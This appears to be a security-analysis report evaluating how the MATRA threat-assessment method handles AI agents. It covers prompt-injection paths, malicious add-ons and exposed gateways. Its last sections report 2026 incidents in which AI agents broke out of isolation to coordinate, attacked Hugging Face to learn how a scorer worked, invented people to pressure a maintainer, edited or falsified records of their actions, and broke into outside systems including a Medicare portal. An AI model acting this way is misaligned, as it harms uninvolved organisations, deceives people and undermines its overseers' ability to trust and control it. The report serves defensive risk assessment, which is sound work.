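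Even a stranger to the developer can be a threat. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost, as with spam. Hidden instructions on a web page are scalable in this sense, because the attacker writes the page once and any agent that visits may read it. The attacker needn't know that the booking platform exists. An assessor who asked whether such a person wants to harm this developer would answer no and wrongly exclude them.

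The argument also applies only to attackers who want money. Herley treats financial attacks separately because other attacks skip the hardest step, turning access into cash. Someone who wants to embarrass the developer or find one person's bookings has succeeded as soon as the records are out.

### Cheaper attacks on small targets

The economic argument depends on the cost of an attack, which language models lower. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers have long had to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable target and using one crude attack on millions. Ordinary people and small firms were safe from careful attacks because these took too much human work. A model that can read a stranger's files and adapt to what it finds could make careful attacks possible on millions of targets.

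Their model of an attack's value has the same parts as Herley's condition:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the weakness and building the attack

Under this formula, software with 10,000 users used to be a poor target because an attack on it costs less to develop than one on software with 10 million users, but not a thousand times less. Carlini and colleagues argue that models could change this by finding easy bugs in obscure software cheaply, and could raise the profit per victim by working out what each victim would pay to protect. They add that unreliability matters less to an attacker than to most users of AI. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model reported a weakness that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value.

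They tested the data-reading part on the Enron emails, about half a million messages sent and received by 150 employees of the American energy company. The attacker in this test already has the files and wants to find anything worth money. A conventional scanning tool processed the whole set for $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, but just under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% were correct. The cheapest suitable models cost roughly $60 to $100. Without human help, a model also found material for blackmail, including an executive's affair with another employee.

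The model did better but cost at least 40 times as much. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the extra cost pays off if a password is worth more than $0.40 to the attacker, assuming that removing false hits costs nothing. The total is between 40 and 67 cents for each of the 150 employees. They expect the cost to fall, and report that GPT-4o mini, a small model, was already more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price.

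In a hypothetical example of how a lower cost affects Herley's sorting problem, one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and a successful attack brings in $2,000.

| | Person does the work | Software does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | $200 | $5 |
| Share of attacks that must succeed (T) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 400 |
| Required sorting ratio (T ÷ d) | 1,000 | 25 |

A ratio of 1,000 is too high for most purposes, but 25 is less than twice what Herley's figures imply for a mammogram. Small firms can therefore become viable targets even if the attacker gets no better at choosing victims, and a model that reads each firm's website first might improve that choice too.

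An agent like OpenClaw could reduce the attacker's costs further. In the Enron test, the attacker pays for the model that reads the emails, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the developer's own agent searches the database at the developer's expense. The attacker would still have to pay for the message and for using the stolen records.

Some of the old limits on attackers' profits still hold. Stolen bank passwords are hard to turn into money because banks reverse fraudulent transfers, and Herley says that the scarce resource is people willing to pass the money on. A language model does not by itself fix that shortage. Competition also limits returns, since attacks that take little money or effort attract many attackers to the same victims. Lower returns don't protect those victims, whose records may be searched by a hundred people instead of one.

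The Enron test covers only what an attacker does after getting in, and cheap analysis of stolen email doesn't prove that anyone is attacking small booking platforms. Carlini and colleagues also thought language models were unlikely to give much help to states and other highly skilled attackers. They were judging the models of early 2025, so an assessor shouldn't assume the same of current ones.

Cheaper attacks have made one common reason for excluding a threat source much weaker, which is that the target is too small to be worth anyone's time. An assessor who wrote that about the booking platform a few years ago was probably right, given the cost of labour. Other reasons still hold. For example, if a partner firm would lose its own income in an outage, a cheaper attack doesn't give it a motive to cause one.

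### Judging intent from outside

Even when assessors agree on what "credible intent" means, they usually have little evidence for judging it. According to Bodeau and colleagues, an organisation that detects an intrusion may still struggle to tell whether it is part of a longer pattern.

They also describe two ways of reading the same intrusion. Some organisations infer the intruder's goal from what the intruder did, perhaps adding a few obvious next steps, so they would assume that someone who stole a customer list wanted the customer list. Others treat the theft as possible preparation and assume that the intruder has better methods in reserve. In the booking case, the narrow reading would keep the intruder for IS6 and might drop it for IS7, while the wider reading would keep it for both. The evidence doesn't settle which reading is right, so leaving the intruder out for IS7 would reflect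 the organisation's habits as much as the intruder's aims.

The name an assessor gives a source can also bias the judgement of its intent. Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012), in *Cyber Threat Metrics*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, criticise threat models that are just lists of labels such as "hacktivists", "nation states" and "malicious insiders", which they say "reinforce preconceived notions regarding motivation and resources". MATRA's taxonomy of hostile sources is a list of this kind. "Supplier" suggests a business that wants to keep its customers, so an assessor may conclude from the word alone that the source lacks intent. But the maker of a free email plugin is also a supplier, and it may have no customers to lose.

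Because attacks are rare, a high rate of correct exclusions wouldn't show that analysts judge intent well. Suppose that ten of 1,000 source-scenario pairs will lead to an attack in the coming year. An analyst who excludes every pair would be right 99% of the time but miss all ten attacks.

| Analyst | Attacks kept in the assessment | Harmless pairs kept | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
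| Drops everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% |
| Recognises 60% of attackers, wrongly suspects 6.5% of the rest | 6 of 10 | About 64 of 990 | 93% |
| Recognises 94% of attackers, wrongly suspects 6.5% of the rest | 9 or 10 of 10 | About 64 of 990 | 94% |

The last row, which uses Herley's mammogram figures, shows how useful the rule could be to a skilled analyst, who would keep about 74 of 1,000 pairs and miss at most one attack in most years. The analyst in the middle row has nearly as high a share of correct verdicts but misses four attacks in ten. Anyone judging how well a team excludes threat sources should therefore count how many actual attacks came from pairs the team had dropped.

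Few teams could do this count for a single agent, because they see too few attacks. Radiologists eventually learn which patients had cancer, but if nobody attacks the booking platform this year, the developer still won't know whether the competitor had no wish to, didn't think of it, or tried something that the agent happened to ignore. The tests that Van hamme and colleagues suggest for improving their likelihood ratings wouldn't help much here, because a test attack shows whether a method works, not whether anyone wants to use it. Operating logs are more useful. Mateski and colleagues suggest counting attacks per month as one clue to an attacker's intent and capability. A run of support emails with hidden text would be good evidence for keeping the malicious customer in the assessment, though their absence would be weak evidence for dropping any threat source.

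### Methods that leave intent out

Since intent is hard to judge, some methods don't use it to decide what to examine. The oldest approach is to assume a determined attacker and defend against every possible attack. Herley accepts this for systems that need very high assurance. For other systems, he objects that it makes trade-offs impossible, because if every defence is necessary, nobody can say which threat is bigger or which protection to add first. The solo developer in the booking case has limited time, and this approach doesn't help them decide how to use it.

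Mateski and colleagues instead replace labels with eight levels of threat, so that different analysts looking at different agencies can reach comparable results. An analyst assigns an attacker a level based on two groups of attributes, commitment and resources, without having to decide what the attacker wants. Commitment covers how far the attacker will go, how well it keeps its activities secret and how long it can spend preparing. Resources cover its technical staff, knowledge and access.

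However, the levels don't connect an attacker to a particular harm. A committed, well-staffed attacker gets the same level for the theft of customer records as for a corrupted memory, so the method can't shorten the list of scenarios. The analyst also still has to guess at how determined the attacker is. And the method assumes hostile intent, since Mateski and colleagues define a threat as a person or organisation that "intends to cause harm". They warn against dismissing the bottom of the scale, because an attacker on the weakest level may reach the same objective as one on the strongest through an unprotected weakness, good timing or luck.

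Li and colleagues go further and organise their benchmark without a list of attackers. They cross five ways in which a risk can enter an agent's work with seven kinds of harm, which gives 35 combinations. Their reason is coverage. Earlier lists mixed routes with results, for example by putting "indirect injection" next to "system damage", and it was hard to see what such a list had missed. The five entries fit the booking deployment easily:

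| Entry in AgentCanary | Example in the booking deployment |
|---|---|
| User interaction | A stranger sends the agent an instruction on Telegram |
| Untrusted external content | A support email or web page contains hidden instructions |
| Compromised skill or tool | The email plugin contains malicious code |
| Persistent memory and state | The agent acts on false material stored earlier |
| Intrinsic failure | The agent cancels paid bookings by mistake, with no attacker involved |

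The five entries include the compromised plugin, which MATRA's case study dropped when it excluded the supplier. An assessor working from them would have had to consider the plugin whether its maker was malicious, careless or the victim of a break-in.

The benchmark doesn't show which combinations matter most, and Li and colleagues say they don't claim that all are equally common or feasible. Laboratory testing of a model can do without that information, but the developer has to decide what to fix this week, and a list without attackers doesn't show which attacks any annoyed customer might try and which only a patient specialist would attempt. MATRA's capability rating also needs a named threat source.

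An assessor could check the list of sources against the five entries before dropping any source. If an entry has no source, like the plugin in the case study, the assessor can see the gap without judging motives. Intent can then help decide which of the remaining pairs to analyse first. At that stage, a mistaken judgement about intent delays the analysis of an attack but doesn't remove it from the assessment.

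## Testing for a viable path to the system

Whether an attacker's input can reach an agent depends mostly on how the system is built, so an assessor can often check this without guessing at anyone's motives. That should make MATRA's access test easier to apply than its intent test. But MATRA describes the access test in two ways, which can lead to different results.

### Targeting and access

In a single sentence, Van hamme and colleagues require both a "viable access path" and a "realistic targeting path", as if the two were the same. But a source whose input can reach the system may not be aiming at this organisation, and the reverse is also possible:

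| | Its input can reach the agent | Its input can't reach the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at this developer | An angry customer who writes to the support address | A rival who sends a poisoned calendar invitation to an agent that has no calendar |
| Doesn't aim at this developer | The author of a malicious add-on that the developer happens to install | Someone scanning the internet for open gateways, if this gateway accepts no outside connections |

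The choice between "access path" and "targeting path" matters most for the author of the add-on. Because this person has never heard of the booking platform, an assessor who looks for a targeting path may leave them out of the assessment, while one who looks for an access path keeps them in.

NIST has a five-level scale for targeting, and it says nothing about access:

| Level | Score out of 10 | What the adversary uses | What the adversary aims at |
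|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | 10 | Information from reconnaissance and earlier attacks | One organisation or function, persistently, including its key information, specific employees, suppliers and partners |
| High | 8 | Information from reconnaissance | One organisation or function, persistently, including its key information and the employees who support it |
| Moderate | 5 | Public information | Specific high-value organisations, programmes or information, persistently |
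| Low | 2 | Public information | A class of high-value organisations or information, and whichever members of it offer an opportunity |
| Very Low | 0 | Not stated | It "may or may not target any specific organizations or classes of organizations" |

The targeting scale mentions suppliers only at its top level, where an adversary is so set on one victim that it will attack the victim's suppliers to get in. But NIST's list of example attacks also includes malware planted in common free or commercial software by an adversary that has no particular organisation in mind and is "simply looking for entry points". Adversaries at either end of the scale can therefore attack through a supplier, so a low targeting rating is not evidence that a source lacks a path.

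The planted malware also fits badly with NIST's advice that adversaries who aren't actively targeting an organisation are not expected to attack it. That advice makes sense when an attacker has to pick a victim and launch something at it, but much less when the attacker plants malware once and the victims download it themselves.

### Finding the paths

MATRA's data flow diagram already contains most of what an assessor needs for finding paths. It marks the trust boundaries, which are the places where information passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. MATRA's assessor uses these boundaries to find attack vectors, after choosing the threat sources. An assessor could use them before making that choice, in three steps:

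1. List everything the agent reads, installs, remembers or obeys.
2. For each item, write down who can put text or code into it.
3. For each of those people, write down who could take over their account or otherwise act through them.

The assessor may have to add installed software by hand, because a data flow diagram usually shows a running system and a plugin installed last month may not appear as a flow. For the booking agent, the list looks roughly like this:

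| What the agent takes in | Who can write to it | Who could act through them |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions on Telegram (obeys) | The developer, and outsiders who can message the agent | Anyone who steals the developer's Telegram session |
| Support email (reads) | Anyone who knows the address | Anyone who takes over a customer's mailbox |
| Web pages (reads) | Site owners, and visitors who can post comments | Anyone who breaks into the site |
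| Booking and sign-up records (reads) | Customers, and anyone who fills in the sign-up form | Anyone who takes over a customer's account |
| Email plugin and other add-ons (installs) | Their makers | Anyone who takes over a maker's account |
| Software packages (installs) | The programmers who maintain them | Anyone who takes over a maintainer's account |
| Language model (obeys) | Anthropic | Anyone who tampers with the model or its training data |
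| Long-term memory (remembers) | The agent itself, using material from any other item | Everyone above |

A stranger could type an instruction into the name field of the sign-up form, and the agent would read it in the developer's own database when handling the everyday request to check the latest sign-ups. The booking and sign-up records are easy to miss as a path to the agent because the case study treats the database as something to protect.

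Memory makes a threat source's path to an agent last longer. According to MITRE, OpenClaw stores material from web pages, user commands and add-ons in the same way, without marking how far to trust it or when it should expire. Someone who wrote a web page that the agent read in March might therefore still influence it in June, even if the page is gone. An assessor who looks only at what the agent reads today would miss this path.

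Following each path one step back is a compromise. One step is enough to find an attacker who uses an innocent supplier. Going further would soon make the list too long, because the plugin's maker also uses other people's code, and those people have suppliers too.

The access test can exclude few of the listed sources in this deployment, because a state, a criminal group or a partner firm can write to the support address as easily as a customer can. Of the seven hostile sources that the case study leaves out, only the two kinds of insider might fail the access test, so the other five could be excluded only for lacking intent.

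The access test also does little to separate the nine impact scenarios. MITRE points out that the same agent takes in untrusted material and carries out powerful actions. Anyone who can make the agent obey can therefore target the access keys, the database or the customers, however they got in. MATRA's instruction to repeat the test for each source-scenario pair would be more useful in a system that divided the work among several agents. For example, if the agent that read the email had no connection to the database, a customer might have a path to some harms but not others.

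### NotPetya and the innocent supplier

NotPetya, destructive malware released in June 2017, is a well-known case of an attacker acting through somebody else's software. The attackers took over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms used to file taxes in Ukraine, and sent the malware out as an update. The US and British governments later blamed the Russian military. Once inside a company, the malware spread between machines on its own, and it soon reached companies far from Ukraine. Maersk, the Danish shipping group, put its loss at $250 million to $300 million.

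Suppose an assessor at Maersk had applied MATRA's tests the year before. The Russian military probably did not want to stop Danish container ships, and the maker of M.E.Doc certainly did not want to harm its customers, so the assessor would have left both out of the assessment. The assessor would have found the path only by asking who could change the accounting software, and then who could break into the company that made it.

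Finding the path wouldn't have shown that an attack was likely. Nearly every program that updates itself offers such a path, and most never deliver an attack. That is a reason to give the pair a low likelihood score, but a pair with a low score stays in the assessment. The booking developer also has less to lose than Maersk did, because malware on one workstation has fewer machines to spread to, but that workstation holds the password to the live database.

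### Malicious add-ons

Attackers were using add-ons to reach OpenClaw users by late January 2026. *ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry of add-ons. Koi judged 341 of them malicious, about 12%, and traced 335 to what seemed to be a single campaign. Underhill (2026) reported the count on 3 February in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, just under 8%.

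Most of these skills had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that listed a helper program to install first. On a Mac, the helper was a password stealer that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, login keys, documents and Telegram sessions. In the booking deployment, a stolen Telegram session could let the thief give the agent orders in the developer's name.

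The attackers disguised their skills as tools many people would want. Koi lists 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills with names similar to that of ClawHub's own command-line program. Another 17 claimed to connect the agent to Google services such as Gmail and Calendar, and a developer setting up support email might look for a skill like that. One skill posed as a weather tool, read OpenClaw's file of secret settings and sent the contents to an outside address, which is similar to the theft of access keys in the case study (IS1).

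If a developer had picked five skills at random at the time of Koi's first count, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would have been

1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47%

Popularity is a weak guide to whether a skill is safe, although a popular skill may be safer than one picked at random. MITRE describes a demonstration in which researchers exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface to make a poisoned skill look trustworthy. The skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

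ClawHub responded to the February reports by adding automatic scans. But Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the scans hadn't blocked between February and May. One account published two of them on 17 May, with much the same fake prerequisite as before. Another skill contained 22 megabytes of padding, which made its file too large for many scanners to read.

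A skill called money-radar is harder to assess because its behaviour could change after installation. Each time someone used it, it fetched a list of financial products from its publisher's server and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could replace the list at any time, so a developer who had checked every line of the skill at installation would still not have known what it would recommend a month later. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

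These numbers count malicious skills that people could download, but don't show how many users installed one or lost anything. The two companies also have a commercial interest in the problem, and Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's product. But the reports describe the malicious code in enough detail for others to check, and they leave little doubt that strangers were trying to reach any OpenClaw user who would install their skills.

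### Attacks on exposed gateways

Other attackers looked for installations they could connect to directly. An OpenClaw gateway normally accepts connections only from its own machine, but many users had opened theirs to the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required a secret token before a visitor could do anything.

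Fogel and Cohen (2026), in *Caught in the Wild*, describe a decoy they set up to imitate such a gateway. The first probes arrived within minutes, and within hours attackers were sending exploits that used the gateway's own protocol. The decoy had no customers, data or enemies, so nobody could have had a motive to attack it in particular.

Later counts of exposed installations vary widely. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates companies' security, found 28,663 internet addresses with exposed control panels, and that 12,812 of the installations were open to remote takeover. Constantinescu (2026) reports in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that the firm's count had passed 135,000 by 12 February. A week later, in *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*, Cheek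 (2026) gave figures of over 30,000 exposed installations and over 312,000 with the default port open.

All these figures count machines that an attacker might reach, whether or not anyone has broken into them. An open port doesn't prove that OpenClaw is running behind it. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed installations to earlier data breaches, but that doesn't show that anyone got in through OpenClaw.

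Cheek, a researcher at the security company Flare, goes further and reports confirmed thefts of access keys and interception of messages. He says exploitation began within 72 hours of OpenClaw's widespread adoption and suggests that both criminal and state groups were involved. But he concedes that formal attribution is limited, and he names no state. His report also labels the malicious-skill campaign with the reference number of a software flaw that MITRE links to a different attack. The report is better evidence that attacks took place than of who carried them out.

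The booking developer's gateway runs on a workstation with default settings, so a stranger scanning the internet can't connect to it directly. But MITRE describes how a researcher built a web link that attacked OpenClaw when the user clicked it. The link made the user's browser send commands to the gateway, which accepted them because the browser was on the same machine. The attacker could then escape the sandbox and take over the computer. According to Cheek, the flaw affected all versions before 2026.1.29. On those versions, an assessor would be wrong to write "no path" for a remote attacker just because the gateway accepts only local connections.

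### Which of these attackers the case study covers

The case study kept the opportunistic outsider as a threat source, and that label fits most of these attackers:

| Attack | Source that fits | Treatment in the case study |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a web page | Opportunistic outsider | Source and path both kept |
| Link that attacks through the developer's browser | Opportunistic outsider | Source kept, but with a different path |
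| Scan for exposed gateways | Opportunistic outsider | Source kept, but with a different path |
| Malicious skill | Opportunistic outsider, established group or supplier | Outsider kept without this path, and the other two left out |
| Hijacked update to an honest add-on | Outsider, established group or nation-state acting through a supplier | Outsider kept without this path, and the others left out |

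The outsider's capability rating of Low to Moderate seems about right for someone who rents a password stealer. The case study's main gap is in the routes it considers for the outsider. Adding a route to a source already on the list is fairly easy, but the gap is hard to spot from a list of sources because a reader who sees "opportunistic outsider" may assume it covers everything an outsider could do.

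A single campaign with 335 skills looks more like the work of an organised group than of a lone opportunist. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* describes attackers who registered as ClawHub developers and uploaded skills in bulk. If an assessor counts them as an established group, the case study omits both the source and the route.

The case study's developer uses only one known add-on, the email plugin, and nothing suggests that it was malicious or came from ClawHub. Although the events don't show that this developer was in danger, they do show that the case study should have given a reason for leaving out the people who make add-ons. Koi's first count had been public for about six weeks by 16 March 2026, when Van hamme and colleagues last consulted many of their online sources.

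### How a path verdict expires

A finding that a threat source has no path to the system applies only to the system as it was when the assessor examined it. Before the developer installed the email plugin, for example, customers couldn't reach the agent by writing to the support address, so an assessor might have left the malicious customer out of the assessment. Installing the plugin gave that customer a path, although the customer's motive and skill hadn't changed.

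Other additions would have similar effects:

| Addition | People who gain a path | Verdict that expires |
|---|---|---|
| Email plugin | Anyone who knows the support address, and the plugin's maker | "Customers can't reach the agent" |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send the developer an invitation | "Only customers and websites supply text" |
| Shared folder | Everyone with permission to edit it, such as a partner firm | "Partners have no access to the workspace" |
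| Second agent that summarises online reviews | Anyone who can post a review | "The agent doesn't read reviews" |

The second agent is the hardest of these to notice, because the developer may see it as part of the same system rather than as a source of outside text. If the booking agent reads the second agent's summaries, everyone who can influence those summaries has a path to the booking agent. The assessor then has to combine the two agents' lists of inputs. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* that failures can spread between components in ways that hide where they began. Van hamme and colleagues say that MATRA may need extensions to follow attacks from one agent to the next.

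Some agents also read what strangers' agents write. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026 and soon attracted thousands of agents. Censys reports that observers saw agents there trying to manipulate or deceive one another, though it was unclear how much of this was performance. A developer who lets the booking agent join such a site gives everyone who controls an account there a path to the agent.

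A finding that a threat source has no viable path to the system can become outdated even when the developer adds nothing. The email plugin may update itself after its maker sells the project, or a researcher may publish a flaw like the one in the local gateway.

### When "no path" is a sound reason

"No path" is a sound reason to leave out a threat source when the attack needs a component the system doesn't have. If the agent has no calendar, nobody can attack it with a calendar invitation, and the assessor can confirm this by checking the list of installed tools. The case study leaves out some attack vectors for the same reason.

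An assessor can safely leave out a threat source whose only path to an agent would be a calendar the agent doesn't have. This holds even if the agent can run shell commands and might be able to install a calendar program, because an attacker who wanted it to do so would first have to reach it in some other way.

A sandbox, an email allow-list or a gateway that accepts only local connections makes an attack harder, but the path to the component behind it is still there if the defence fails. The attack on the local gateway succeeded although the gateway was working as designed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes guidance on nuclear security, has a rule against counting existing defences when deciding which adversaries to consider. In MATRA, defences belong in the residual success likelihood, which can be Low while the threat source stays in the assessment.

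An assessor can drop a source entirely for lack of access only after finding that the source can't write to anything the agent takes in, either directly or through someone else. This is possible for a narrow agent, such as one that only renames the owner's own photographs on one computer and has no email, browser, messaging account or add-ons. A competitor can't send this agent anything directly, so the assessor can drop the competitor unless it could act through the makers of the agent's software or model. Those makers still have a path, because the agent runs what they supply.

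## Harm without hostile intent: accidents and AI agents acting outside their task

MATRA's rule keeps only threat sources with a credible motivation. Accidents have no motive, so applying the rule to them would exclude them all, including the wrongly cancelled bookings (IS8), where the developer only wanted to clear out old unpaid ones. Van hamme and colleagues avoid this by exempting accidents from the test and estimating their likelihood in another way.

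### How MATRA handles accidents

The estimate starts from the inherent likelihood of the mistake rather than from anyone's capability. In IS8, harm occurs only if the model writes a command that differs from what the developer asked for and that command changes data. A garbled command that the database rejects does no harm, and neither does a wrong command that only reads records.

Because the agent runs its commands without asking anyone, nearly every wrong command that could change data will change it, so the chance of harm is close to the chance of a mistake. MATRA therefore always requires an accidental source for such agents. Van hamme and colleagues suggest running each change provisionally and having a person confirm it before the database makes it permanent. The model would make as many mistakes as before, but a developer who expected to cancel 40 bookings would probably notice a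 request to confirm 4,000.

MATRA treats capability as irrelevant to accidents, which may be wrong when an AI agent causes the accident. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested agents that control a robot arm on 36 tasks. In some of these, a well-meaning user asks for something that is dangerous in the circumstances, such as wiping a power strip when the cloth is wet. The agents reached an unsafe outcome in 71% to 100% of such tasks, depending on the model and its settings, and never refused or asked for confirmation. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 71% at its lowest reasoning effort to 94% at its highest. Sun and Zhang suggest that a more capable agent is more likely to complete a harmful task.

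The tasks were chosen because they were dangerous, so the percentages don't show how often everyday requests go wrong. But the results suggest that an assessor should re-estimate the inherent likelihood of an accident after upgrading the model, even if the upgrade makes the agent better at its job.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The accidents in MATRA's list are user errors and failures of automated processes. It has no entry for another organisation's AI agent that breaks into a system while doing a job its owner gave it. Several organisations encountered such agents in 2026.

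In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of secret data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt was under contract to it.

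Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they seem to have believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face, apparently hoping to find records of other test runs and learn from them how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check.

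On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning it found a way to upload a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's server give out unrelated data. By the afternoon another agent was running its own code on the company's servers, and the agents then spread through the internal systems. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing. The agents also ran code in a computing environment rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

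OpenAI's agents had interfered with an outside site before. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of them hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters published the story.

### An open-source project and three companies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests at the end of July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models had open access to the internet. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

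Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent strangers messages and files intended to make them, or their AI coding assistants, run malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

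Other victims were less lucky. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which led to break-ins at three organisations:

- An exercise used a made-up company whose name matched a real website. In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
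- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One was a security company's scanner, from which the agent took credentials that it used to get further into the company.
- An unreleased model that couldn't reach its assigned target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application by well-known methods. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

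Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in. Nothing about the victims would have suggested a motive. The agents reached one because of its name, one because it downloaded packages automatically, and one because a scan found it.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In the tests so far, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic had told the agents to hack something, but the agent that broke into an Australian government website in June was looking up public spending on medicine for an internal OpenAI test. One site it visited was a portal with statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the portal blocked the agent from some information and the agent chose to "scale the fence".

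Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives details from OpenAI's notification email and other documents the government later released. The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

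OpenAI sent the email on 10 September, 12 weeks after the break-in, to an address for tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw it the next day. On 15 September the agency confirmed the weakness, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

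### Would these victims have kept the source?

An assessor can miss a threat source by never listing it, or by considering it and then excluding it. Someone else's AI agent was probably never listed in any of these cases, since neither NIST's list nor MATRA's includes it. An assessor who had added it would then have excluded it under the intent test, because neither the developers nor AISI meant the victims any harm.

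The two failures need different fixes. Adding the agent to the list of threat sources makes the assessor consider it, but achieves nothing if the assessor then rules it out because its owner has no hostile intent towards the organisation. Relaxing the intent test doesn't help with a source that nobody has thought of.

A human attacker using the same route might still have been in the assessment. None of the victims has published the assessment it made beforehand, so the verdicts here are guesses at what a reasonable assessor would have decided:

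| Outside party | Closest human source | Would the rule have kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Outsider or criminal group that uploads malicious files | Yes, because anyone can upload and the servers hold other firms' data |
| Open-source project | Outsider or state that wants its code in other people's software | Yes |
| Company with the matching name | Opportunistic outsider | Probably, for theft of customer data |
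| Security company | Outsider who publishes malicious packages | Yes, because the company scans for such packages |
| Company found by scanning | Opportunistic outsider | Probably |
| Medicare statistics portal | Outsider who wants unpublished statistics | Doubtful |

The human stand-in protects an organisation only as far as the assessor rates it correctly. MATRA's case study rates the opportunistic outsider's capability as Low to Moderate, but 700 agents that share their discoveries are well above that. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. The security company had a different problem. It surely expected malicious packages, but Anthropic believes the company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

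The rule itself would most likely have failed in the case of the Medicare portal. The portal mostly gave researchers aggregated figures, so an assessor could reasonably have doubted that anyone would break into it to read statistics. An AI agent did so because somebody had asked it a question and the portal had withheld part of the answer. Dropping the pair would have mattered little if the harm had stopped at the statistics. But an attacker could do more harm with a weakness that lets a stranger give the server instructions.

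The booking platform could face the same kind of threat source through its support address. Suppose an honest customer tells their own AI agent to get a refund. The agent writes to support, is refused, and tries again with a message that hides instructions for the developer's agent. Unlike the malicious customer in the case study, this customer means no harm and may never learn what the agent wrote.

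### Accident, adversary or something else

An assessor who wants to include such agents has to decide which kind of source they are, because that determines what the assessor rates.

Calling these incidents accidents fits the owners' intentions. Kwon described the Australian breach as accidental, and Anthropic considers its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the model in the test. Classifying them as accidents also prevents assessors from dropping the agent for lack of a motive, because MATRA exempts accidents from the intent test.

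MATRA treats an accident as a single mistake that a control either stops or doesn't. If the booking agent has a read-only database account and writes a command that would cancel the wrong bookings, the database rejects the command and the accident ends there. But an agent that keeps trying might search the workspace for another way to finish the job and find the live database password, which is in a file there. The assessor would then have overestimated how much the read-only account protects the bookings. The Medicare agent also kept trying after the portal rejected it.

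From the victim's side, the agents looked like adversaries. They stole credentials, and one of AISI's agents invented people to deceive a maintainer. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, OpenAI's agents had falsified the record of some of their own commands, though only in small tests. In its first statement, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Hugging Face compared the intrusion to the "agentic attacker" the industry had been expecting and said the model behind it was still unknown. A company in that position has to defend itself the same way whatever the attacker wants. NIST's definition of an adversary covers anyone who conducts harmful activities, with or without intent. An assessor who treats the agent as an adversary also has to rate its capability, which MATRA leaves out for accidents.

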